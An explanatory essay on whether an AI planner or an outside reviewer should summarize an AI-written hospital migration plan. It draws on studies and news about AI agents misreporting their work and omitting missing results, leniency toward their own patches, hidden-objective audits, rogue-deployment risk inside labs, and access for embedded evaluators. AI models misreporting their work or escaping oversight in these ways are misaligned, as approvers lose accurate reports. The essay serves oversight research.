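In one example, a manager approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The summary recorded only the approval, with a condition attached. Chu restarted the agent from the same moment, sometimes with the original summary and sometimes with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. Over two sets of runs, replacing false permissions cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu pooled those sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

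The effects of invented restrictions were less certain. Chu's planned test found no significant change in how often the agent asked for confirmation, and a follow-up found only a fragile one. The restrictions themselves were easier to prevent. The agents' instructions had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval, and the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before.

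For the hospital group, an invented permission would be rare but serious. After reading in the summary that the wards have agreed to four hours without records, the operations director has little reason to ask them. The claim is easy to check if the planner has to name who agreed and point to the message.

### Before anything has run

Nearly all of these reports describe finished work, but the operations director has to decide about work that nobody has started. How much of the evidence applies to that decision depends on the kind of claim.

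The OverclaimBench results apply fairly directly to claims about the planning, such as which documents the planner read, because the agents in that test read files to write a brief. If the planner skipped some documents, those results give no reason to expect it to say so unprompted.

Familiarity with the subject may make an author less accurate about what the plan contains. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a defective proof, in some runs it approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the proof it expected rather than the one it was given. Similarly, a planner might tell the director that two copies of every record will exist before the old system shuts down, because that is standard practice, even if the plan has two steps in the wrong order.

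Claims about what will happen on the weekend of the move cannot yet be checked against a record. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. That figure does not transfer to a hospital, because those plans were mostly short and informal, and a hospital would hold its planner more strictly to an approved plan. The finding still means that a faithful summary of a plan can be a poor prediction. A summary written before execution cannot drift towards an abandoned plan, but it could perhaps drift towards an early outline that the finished plan no longer follows. None of these studies tested that.

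### The same patch in a new session

Research on how models judge their own proposals is closer to the moment of approval. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches, which are small changes to a program, and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. Running the program's tests then showed which patches worked. The rating took place in one of three settings:

- in the same reply as the patch,
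- in the model's next reply, with the patch in its own earlier message,
- in a new session, where the patch arrived in the user's message as a proposal with no named author.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in a new session, 0.89 in the same reply as the patch and 0.92 in the next reply. Compared with the new session, ratings in the original conversation rose more for incorrect patches, which readers most need to be warned about, than for correct ones.

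The effect was larger in some security tests. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

In new sessions, changing the stated author usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Putting a patch in the model's own turn wasn't enough by itself to produce leniency either. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches when the researchers presented them as Claude's own earlier messages. In the coding tests, models were most lenient when they had written the patch themselves and it appeared in their own turn. In some of the other tests, which covered risky actions in emails and web pages, models were also lenient towards actions they had not produced.

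This is a good reason to give the plan to a fresh-context copy as a document rather than ask the planner to assess it at the end of its session. The copy can still keep some of the session's knowledge. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the transcript into the new session along with the action, and the new session could also include the planner's notes on the staged move.

But more accurate ratings don't guarantee better summaries. Song's fresh sessions found barely more planted errors than the original sessions did, perhaps because a fresh session can give weak work a lower score without being able to identify the fault. A fresh session also keeps the habits the model learned in training.

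An experiment in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) suggests that some of those habits have little to do with defending one's own work. Rocchia gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of work it had not done. In each, a tool had accepted a broad query but never returned the results, and the user then asked a question that only those results could answer. The model usually answered from the results of an older, narrower query. According to an AI judge, 73 of the 100 answers did not mention that anything was missing. When Rocchia asked directly whether any results had failed to arrive, the model said yes for every log, so it was able to detect the gap.

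### Rewarding the author for an honest account

Training can change how a model is rewarded for its account, whereas a new session changes the setting in which the model gives it. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to follow the main answer with a *confession*, a separate report on how they had behaved. According to Rocchia, the reward for the confession depends on its honesty and is independent of the main answer.

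For the hospital planner, the split would roughly mean that one grader scores the plan and another scores the confession only on whether it is accurate and complete. If the planner confesses that it rejected a safer route to save three weeks, the plan's score stays the same and the confession's score goes up. The same admission might have lowered a single combined score. The split is meant to remove the author's stake in how it describes the plan, while the author keeps everything it knows from its session.

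*Split Personality Training* (2026) credits the method with a low rate of false negatives, meaning that the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. But it warns that the training adjusts the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse or create a trade-off between honesty and ability. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays off while the model does its main task. Training the adapter then cannot change how the model makes its plans.

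Separate rewards still depend on a grader that can recognize an honest confession. The grader can check a log to see whether the planner opened a file. Checking whether three weeks was the real reason the planner rejected the staged move is much harder, and a grader that guesses wrong would reward a plausible story. Khullar and colleagues found leniency when models judge their own output, and they list confessions among the techniques that involve such self-judgment. They did not test whether training for honesty removes the leniency.

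OpenAI also trained its models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, apparently with limited success. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody can tell how much the training helped without comparing them to a version that skipped it.

Prompting takes fewer resources than training, and its results are mixed. Xu and colleagues monitored the activations of three small open models for signs that a report was about to overstate success. When the risk looked high, they prompted the agent to check its claims against its own history, which cut unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average. Most of the failures came from tasks in which the researchers had made files or tools unavailable, so the agent had something definite to find when it checked.

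Rocchia tried adding a form to the answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In 71 of 100 cases, the model wrote in that section that nothing was unresolved, although the query was still pending. In a second run, the model mentioned the gap in the form only when it also did so in the answer. Adding "Be honest in your response." to the request improved the answers more, cutting omissions from 73 to 9, but most of the improved answers still used the old data and only added a caveat. Rocchia designed the form and disclosed that interest. The AI judge was reliable on whether an answer mentioned the gap, but not at telling a caveat from a clear refusal to answer.

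A form with a box for "open issues" may therefore add little to the hospital summary. A specific question is more likely to help. When Rocchia asked about missing results, the model found them every time. If the operations director asks whether the planner considered a slower and safer route, the answer is in the planner's session. The session also contains enough to establish whether any clinic had agreed to the downtime, but someone at the hospital would have to think to ask.

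## Deciding who should write the summary

A slanted account can be more accurate than an impartial guess. Suppose the operations director wants to know how many hours the wards will go without records on the weekend of the move. The planner worked out the timing of every step but understates the total by two hours. An outside reviewer has no reason to favor a high or low figure but has to guess how long some steps will take. The reviewer is typically off by about three hours in either direction, so the director should use the planner's figure.

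### A biased author against a noisy outsider

Call the true number of hours θ. The author reports θ + b, where b is its *bias*, a fixed error in one direction. The outsider reports θ + ε, where ε is *noise*, an error that varies at random and averages zero. Statisticians usually compare such errors by squaring them and taking the average, which makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. The author's average squared error is b². The outsider's is the variance of its noise, v. The author is the better source when

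$$b^2 < v$$

In the example, b² is 4 and v is 9. If the planner understated the outage by four hours instead of two, its squared error would be 16, which is greater than v, so the director should prefer the outsider.

A reader who knows an author's bias can correct for it, as people do with builders' estimates. If the planner always understates downtime by two hours, the director can add two hours and get the exact figure, which no outside reviewer could improve on.

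The correction works less well when the bias varies. If a planner understates by two hours on average, but by nothing on some plans and by four hours on others, adding two hours removes only the average bias. The variance of the bias, s², remains, so the comparison is now between s² and v. For a reader who knows the average, a large but steady bias does less harm than a small one that varies. The evidence on AI authors suggests that their bias varies. In the review jobs that Smyth and colleagues set, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in some of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest, so no fixed correction would have suited both groups.

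Another assumption of the model is that bias is the author's only source of error. This is roughly right for the staged move, which the planner weighed in its own session. It is wrong for clinic downtime, where the planner errs out of ignorance and a reviewer who has worked in a hospital would do better. The best writer can therefore differ between claims in the same summary.

### When the author anticipates the correction

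Subtracting a known bias works only if the planner keeps reporting as before. If it wants the director to expect a short outage, and the director has started adding two hours, it can understate the outage by four. The director then adds four, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out where such a contest ends. In its model, a sender knows the truth and a receiver makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

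The standard example shows why. Suppose the director has to decide what share of the hospital group to move in the first weekend, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Only the planner knows the right share, x, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The director wants to move exactly x, and the planner wants to move x + 0.1. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the share that moves and the share they wanted.

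The planner can't credibly report x itself, because if the director believed its figures, it would do best to report 0.1 too much. It can credibly say "a little" or "a lot":

1. The planner says "a little" when x is below 0.3 and "a lot" when x is above 0.3.
2. On hearing "a little", the director moves 0.15, the middle of the lower range. On hearing "a lot", the director moves 0.65, the middle of the upper range.
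3. When x is exactly 0.3, the planner wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by choosing one phrase over the other. Below 0.3 it prefers the smaller move and above 0.3 the larger one, so it has no reason to lie.

More ranges would give the director more information, but the planner will report honestly only if each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 wide.

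A value that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width L has variance L²/12. The truth lies in the lower range 30% of the time and in the upper range 70% of the time, so the error variance left after the planner's report is

$$0.3 \times \frac{0.3^2}{12} + 0.7 \times \frac{0.7^2}{12} \approx 0.031$$

With no report, the error variance would be 1/12, or 0.083, so the planner's two phrases remove nearly two-thirds of the director's uncertainty. An outsider does better only if its report leaves an error variance below 0.031, which means a typical error of less than about 0.18. This is much easier than in the simple model, where the director could subtract a known bias of 0.1 and no outsider could do better.

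The calculation assumes that the planner can say anything without penalty and that nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The hospital summary contains some claims that can be checked and some that can't. The log shows whether the planner read every hospital's network documents, so a planner that skipped some would do better to leave that out than to lie. But no log can show whether the staged move was worth three weeks. When lying is impossible, a reader can treat silence as bad news, but only on subjects the reader has thought of. The director has never heard of the staged move and won't notice that the summary doesn't mention it.

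The model also assumes that the sender adjusts its report to the reader's expected reaction. Whether AI planners do this when they summarize plans is an open question, but they could do it without intending to. If training rewards summaries that win approval, and graders start to discount what they read, further training will tend to favour stronger claims.

I would not read the two categories as a forecast, because small changes to the model can change its results. *Noisy talk* shows that in the same example, adding a little random error to the communication can raise welfare at almost every level of bias.

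### Letting the planner decide

If so much gets lost in the report, the director might do better to let the planner choose. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker should let a better-informed agent decide, rather than ask it for a report, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, a planner free to choose moves x + 0.1. The director's loss is then 0.1², or 0.01, compared with 0.031 after a report. Other levels of bias give the following losses.

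| Planner's bias | Categories it can credibly report | Director's average loss after the report | Director's loss if the planner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 (the report conveys nothing) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, delegation is better whenever the planner can credibly convey anything at all. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Taken at face value, that is an argument against having an operations director approve the plan. Dessein (2000) had described a compromise in a working paper, which is to give the decision to an intermediary. This limits the loss of control while preserving enough communication.

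The case for delegation weakens when the choice is yes or no, as it nearly is for the operations director. *Accept or Reject* finds that if the decision-maker has no information of their own, an informative report and delegation lead to the same outcome. The agent recommends the good projects and some bad ones, in a mix that is still worth accepting. The more biased the agent, the more bad projects get through. A director who knows only what is in the planner's summary, and follows it, has in effect let the planner decide. The director's approval adds something only if the director also has information from another source.

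Delegation can also change what an expert chooses to learn. In the model of Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who will make the decision learns only what serves the expert's own preferences. If the expert has to persuade someone else instead, that person will discount advice based on such one-sided information. In some problems, the expert therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both, and communication works better than delegation. By the same logic, a planner that has to satisfy a director who asks about the wards has more reason to open a clinic timetable than one that can start the move by itself.

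### When two accounts beat one

The director could also ask both writers for a figure and take a weighted average. Let A be the variance of the author's error, after correcting for its average bias, and B the variance of the outsider's. The two errors have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Their covariance is C = ρ√(AB). If the director gives the author's figure weight w and the outsider's figure weight 1 − w, the error variance of the average is

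$$w^2A + (1-w)^2B + 2w(1-w)C$$

The best weight is where a small change in w makes no difference, so the derivative is zero. Dividing the derivative by two gives

$$wA - (1-w)B + (1-2w)C = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad w = \frac{B-C}{A+B-2C}$$

Putting this weight back into the first expression gives the smallest error variance the pair can reach:

$$\frac{AB - C^2}{A+B-2C}$$

The more accurate writer gets more weight, and the second writer helps to the extent that its mistakes cancel the first writer's. Mistakes that both make cannot cancel.

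Suppose the author's error variance is 4. The outsider's is 9 without access to the planner and 5 with it.

| Outsider's error variance | Correlation | Best weight on the author | Error variance of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (no access) | 0 | 69% | 2.77 |
| 9 (no access) | 0.6 | 93% | 3.97 |
| 5 (access) | 0.6 | 64% | 3.52 |
| 5 (access) | 0.2 | 57% | 2.66 |

Even an outsider much less accurate than the author cuts the error variance from 4 to 2.77 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the same outsider cuts it only to 3.97, which hardly justifies the time. At a correlation of two-thirds, the outsider would add nothing.

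Access makes the outsider more accurate, but it can also make the outsider less useful as a second opinion if the outsider absorbs the planner's assumptions. In this invented example, if absorbing them raises the correlation from 0 to 0.6, the pair does worse than it did without access (3.52 against 2.77, where lower is better). If the correlation rises only to 0.2, the pair does slightly better. The break-even point is about 0.25.

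An outside reviewer could adopt the planner's errors, for example by reading in its notes that every database copies at full speed and not questioning it. A copy of the planner with a fresh context might assume the same thing without reading the notes, because it had the same training. People influence one another too. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, ran a field experiment on this in scientific peer review, reasoning that the quality of a committee's decisions depends crucially on how its members influence each other. A simple precaution is to have the reviewer write down its own estimate before seeing the planner's.

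Averaging makes sense for a number of hours but not for omissions. The director wants every important fact that either writer mentions, so the risk is that both leave out the same one. Suppose the author omits 30% of the important facts and the outsider 40%. If their omissions are independent, 12% of the facts will be missing from both summaries. If the omissions have a correlation of 0.6, about 25% will be, which is not much better than the author alone. A pair is close to ideal for the two hidden facts in the hospital plan, since an experienced outsider would think of the clinics and the planner knows about the staged move, though it still has to mention it.

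### Expertise and bias among grant reviewers

Research funding provides evidence on this tradeoff. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists score grant applications. Reviewers know most about work close to their own, but they may also favour it. The economist Danielle Li measured both effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). The detailed figures below come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), which covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

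Li adapts the model of Sobel and Crawford to a yes-or-no decision. A biased reviewer recommends some applications that fall short of the committee's standard. While the bias is small, the committee still follows the advice because it values what the reviewer knows. Past a certain level of bias, it ignores the advice and loses the benefit of the reviewer's expertise.

To separate expertise from bias, Li used the fact that they affect good and bad applications differently. Bias raises the chances of every application close to the reviewer's work, whatever its quality. Expertise raises the chances of the good ones and lowers those of the bad ones. Leaving out the control variables, her equation is

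$$D = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 Q + \alpha_2 R + \alpha_3 RQ$$

Here D is whether the application wins funding, Q is its quality, and R is whether it is close to a reviewer's own work. The coefficient α₂ measures bias, and α₃ measures expertise, because it shows how much more closely funding follows quality when a reviewer knows the area.

Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants usually have publishable results already, so she counted later citations to papers they published on the same topic within a year of the review. That was too soon for the grant to have paid for the work.

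Another difficulty was that good scientists tend to have more reviewers who know their work. Li called a reviewer close if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. She then compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of *permanent* ones among them. Permanent committee members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones, partly because they write more of the initial assessments. Otherwise the two groups looked much alike.

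One additional permanent reviewer who knew an applicant's work raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributes 0.5 points of that increase to bias. To gain as much on merit, an application would have had to be about a quarter of a standard deviation better. But committees also judged applications more accurately when a permanent member knew the applicant's work. Their decisions were over 50% more responsive to quality than when only a temporary member knew it.

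Li then estimated that if the committees had treated close applicants like any others, about 2,500 decisions would have changed and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer publications and citations. In the published article, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at about 3%.

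The committees varied widely around that average. In the bottom quarter to third of them, better applications were less likely to win funding, though some of those committees may have had other aims, such as supporting new investigators.

Li compared outsiders who knew more about the subject with outsiders who knew less, so the result is not evidence for letting authors summarize their own plans. A close reviewer did not write the application and does not receive the grant, and NIH rules kept applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote. In the hospital case, the close reviewer would be an engineer who has moved records for another hospital group and perhaps likes single-weekend moves because she did hers that way. Li's result is a reason to choose her over a reviewer who has never seen a migration, even if she is a little partial.

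One of Li's own examples is closer to the planner's position. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she points out that many doctors learn about new drugs from company representatives, who know a lot about the drugs and also want to sell them. She doesn't estimate whether the representatives' expertise or their bias has the larger effect, and she warns that in fields such as financial regulation, bias may well outweigh expertise.

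A reviewer whose own work is close to the plan could be biased for or against it. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers rated work close to their own more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues also argue that scores depend systematically on how far a proposal is from the evaluator's expertise. The engineer might like the single weekend because it resembles her own project, or attack it because she remembers what went wrong.

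### Quantities nobody has measured for AI plans

The director can't yet apply any of these formulas to the hospital summary, because no one has the numbers they require. Researchers have counted how often AI authors mislead their readers, but they haven't measured how far the authors' accounts of plans are off in hours, money or risk, or how much that error varies from plan to plan, so b and s² are unknown. Nor has anyone measured v by having outside reviewers estimate the same quantities for the same plans. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations is on a different scale and can't be converted into any of these numbers.

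The correlation between a planner's errors and a reviewer's is also unknown, as is the effect of access on it. This may be the most useful number to measure, because whether a second account is worth having depends on it. It could also differ a great deal between a fresh-context copy, another company's model and a human engineer. Nobody has tested whether planners exaggerate more once approvers begin to discount what they write. Such a test would show whether approvers can keep correcting for a known bias.

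Li's method could in principle work for AI plans. Approvers would decide on a set of plans, some summarized by their author and some by an outsider. If the author's summaries won more approvals for good and bad plans alike, that would show bias. If they made approvals follow the quality of the plans more closely, that would show that the author's knowledge was useful. The quality of rejected plans would be hard to measure. Li could look up the papers of scientists who had missed out on a grant, but a rejected migration has no results unless somebody runs it on a test system.

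## Giving an outside reviewer access to the planner

An outside reviewer who has only the text of the hospital plan can't report that the planner compared two routes and rejected the safer one, but a reviewer with more access could. However, a reviewer who spends longer with the planner may also start making the same mistakes, and in the earlier calculation a second account that shared most of the author's errors was hardly worth the time. The value of access depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see and on who decides that.

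### Five levels of access

A reviewer who has only the plan's text can check that no step shuts down a database before its second copy exists. An experienced reviewer would also notice that none of the 400 steps involves a clinic. Reading the plan might take a day or two. Sharing even the text creates a security risk, because it lists the group's servers and the hours when they will have no backup, which would help an attacker.

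Questioning the planner adds perhaps an hour and could reveal the staged move, if the reviewer thinks to ask about slower options. The most useful questions are about facts in the session, such as which documents the planner opened. Asking what influenced the planner is much less useful, because an untrained model did very poorly at predicting the effect of a hint. The reviewer should also question a copy of the session rather than the original, since a remark like "Isn't one weekend very short?" could prompt the planner to change the plan before the director reads it.

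A reviewer who can rerun the planner can test what influenced the plan instead of relying on the planner's own account. The reviewer can start new sessions with one thing changed, such as deleting a remark that most groups move in a weekend, and see which route the planner chooses. It could also add a clinic timetable to the files. If the planner then allows for downtime, the group can fix the gap by supplying the timetable. If it still ignores the wards, the group has reason to doubt it on any plan that affects patients. Each change needs several runs, because the same instructions can produce different plans, and each run uses about as much computing as the original. The reviewer also needs every file the planner had, so the group has to share its network documents as well as the plan.

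The hospital group can grant all of this by itself, provided it kept the session. Only the planner's developer can give access to the model's internals and training data. From these, a reviewer might learn whether training rewarded summaries that won approval, which would settle whether the planner has a stake. The reviewer would learn little about this plan, since nothing in them concerns these wards. The work could take weeks or months, and a leak could do lasting damage, because thieves can run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards.

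A reviewer with staff-level presence works at the developer and sees roughly what an employee sees. The reviewer might learn from the engineers that the planner tends to leave out people who don't appear in its files, or how the company handled earlier complaints. This takes months and exposes most of the developer's secrets. No hospital group could arrange it for one migration. But the findings would apply to every plan the model makes, so many customers could benefit from a single review.

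Reviewers also have secrets to protect. If the developer saw the reviewer's altered instructions in advance, it could train the planner to do well on those cases. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines the privacy needs of model owners and evaluators, and considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to meet both.

### What deeper access has found

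Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the known quirks of reward models, the automated graders used in training, and the model would not readily admit to this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, and did not find it.

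The result is striking, but the sample was very small. The teams had different members, and since the three successful teams had both the parameters and the data, their success doesn't show which was more important. The researchers had also planted the objective partly through training documents that described the quirks, so a team could find strong clues by searching the data. There would be no such documents to find if a planner had learned to make its plans look better than they were because graders liked flattering descriptions.

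*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link an auditor's access to the confidence its opinion deserves. Each level adds to the access of the one before.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor may see | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, its reasoning traces, and some non-public information | Possible now |
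| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, some training data, records of incidents, and staff from several departments | Expected in 2026, with more investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, and any area of concern | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

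Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch intentional deception. Only at the highest level could they rule out deception serious enough to matter. A favourable report from an outsider who had limited access for a few weeks therefore gives an approver some evidence that the author was careful, but little evidence that it was honest.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the whole. Auditors can easily check what is easiest to understand instead of what is riskiest. TSB's testing had this problem because tests of one data centre could not show where the other differed. Greater access reduces this risk only if the reviewer can choose what to examine.

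The scale is a proposal, and nobody has measured how many more errors an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and would presumably get more work if the scale were adopted.

METR has reviewed reports that Anthropic wrote about itself, but METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about the models' capabilities and how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the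 means to make it highly robust.

An outsider with only public information could not have tested unreleased models, and none of the four companies could have written an account based on the others' confidential material. METR made limited use of its access to all four companies' material, though, because it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

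METR came closer to staff-level presence when it investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

The investigators then had far more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says their report acknowledged relying heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although such agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The hospital's reviewer could have the same problem with a long planning transcript. If it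 has another AI system summarize the transcript, it must decide how far to trust that summary, much as the director must with the planner's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that only staff-level access would have been enough. Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo was preparing to do this kind of work at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the transcripts that turned up on the third visit give the argument some support.

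### How access can change what the reviewer writes

A reviewer facing thousands of pages will want someone to suggest where to start. The hospital's planner would probably suggest the database steps, since it gave them the most thought. The reviewer might then spend its time confirming that those steps are sound and never get to the clinics, even if the planner didn't intend to steer it away from them.

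An author can also influence how a finished report reads. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said the process removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But emphasis still matters, because a director who has one evening to read a summary may remember only the first page. Moving the staged route from page one to page nine could have much the same effect as deleting it.

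Reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. METR, which is unusually open about this, says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot as well as smaller decisions. It let any company withdraw without public notice until that company approved the use of its information, and it contested relatively few redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful writer drops weak claims, but one who depends on goodwill may drop the unflattering ones more readily than the flattering ones. METR stands by its conclusions, but outside readers can't check what it left out.

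The same concern can extend to other reviewers' access. METR and Redwood said that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. That aim is reasonable and could lead to more reviews, but it also means that someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI was reading an account written partly with future access in mind.

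An unpaid reviewer who hopes to be invited back still has something to gain from a favourable report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* lists some of METR's disclosed ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it can use their products without paying for all the computing power. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people involved in the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company employees.

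Authors can also limit a review through its schedule. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". When the deadline is short, the reviewer has to rely on the author's guidance because there is no time to look elsewhere.

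### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company, examine their safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

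Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take information to rivals. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

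The companies have legitimate secrets, but those secrets can overlap with the evidence about a model's risk. A developer might let a reviewer write that the hospital planner overstates how thoroughly it checks its work, but redact the supporting test results as confidential. The director would then know the reviewer's conclusion but couldn't judge how serious the problem was. Anthropic's reservation about new firms also affects the evaluators in the weakest position to object, and a new firm may have the fewest ties to the company.

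Some of the protections under discussion have drawbacks. Having company employees watch the evaluators at work could make staff less willing to speak frankly. Barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would protect secrets, but it would also leave an evaluator with fewer clients and fewer chances to notice when one company's practice is unusual.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The choice raised a separate objection, that Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR describes that relationship as encouraging businesses to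 adopt Anthropic's tools. An open letter from evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic did not respond when NPR asked about the arrangement. Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the possible conflict. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

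None of this is evidence that Faculty will write a lenient report. Its engineers may be excellent, and the access NPR describes is greater than earlier outside evaluators had. But an unfavorable report on Anthropic's safety could make Anthropic's tools harder to sell, and selling them is part of Accenture's business. The hospital group would face a similar conflict of interest if it hired a reviewer that also sold the planner to hospitals.

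### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organizations. The agreements differ considerably in subject and conditions.

| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which employees they may interview |
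| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training based on rewards | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid, and no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

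The access OpenAI may give assessors includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This goes well beyond questions and reruns, but it is less than staff have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

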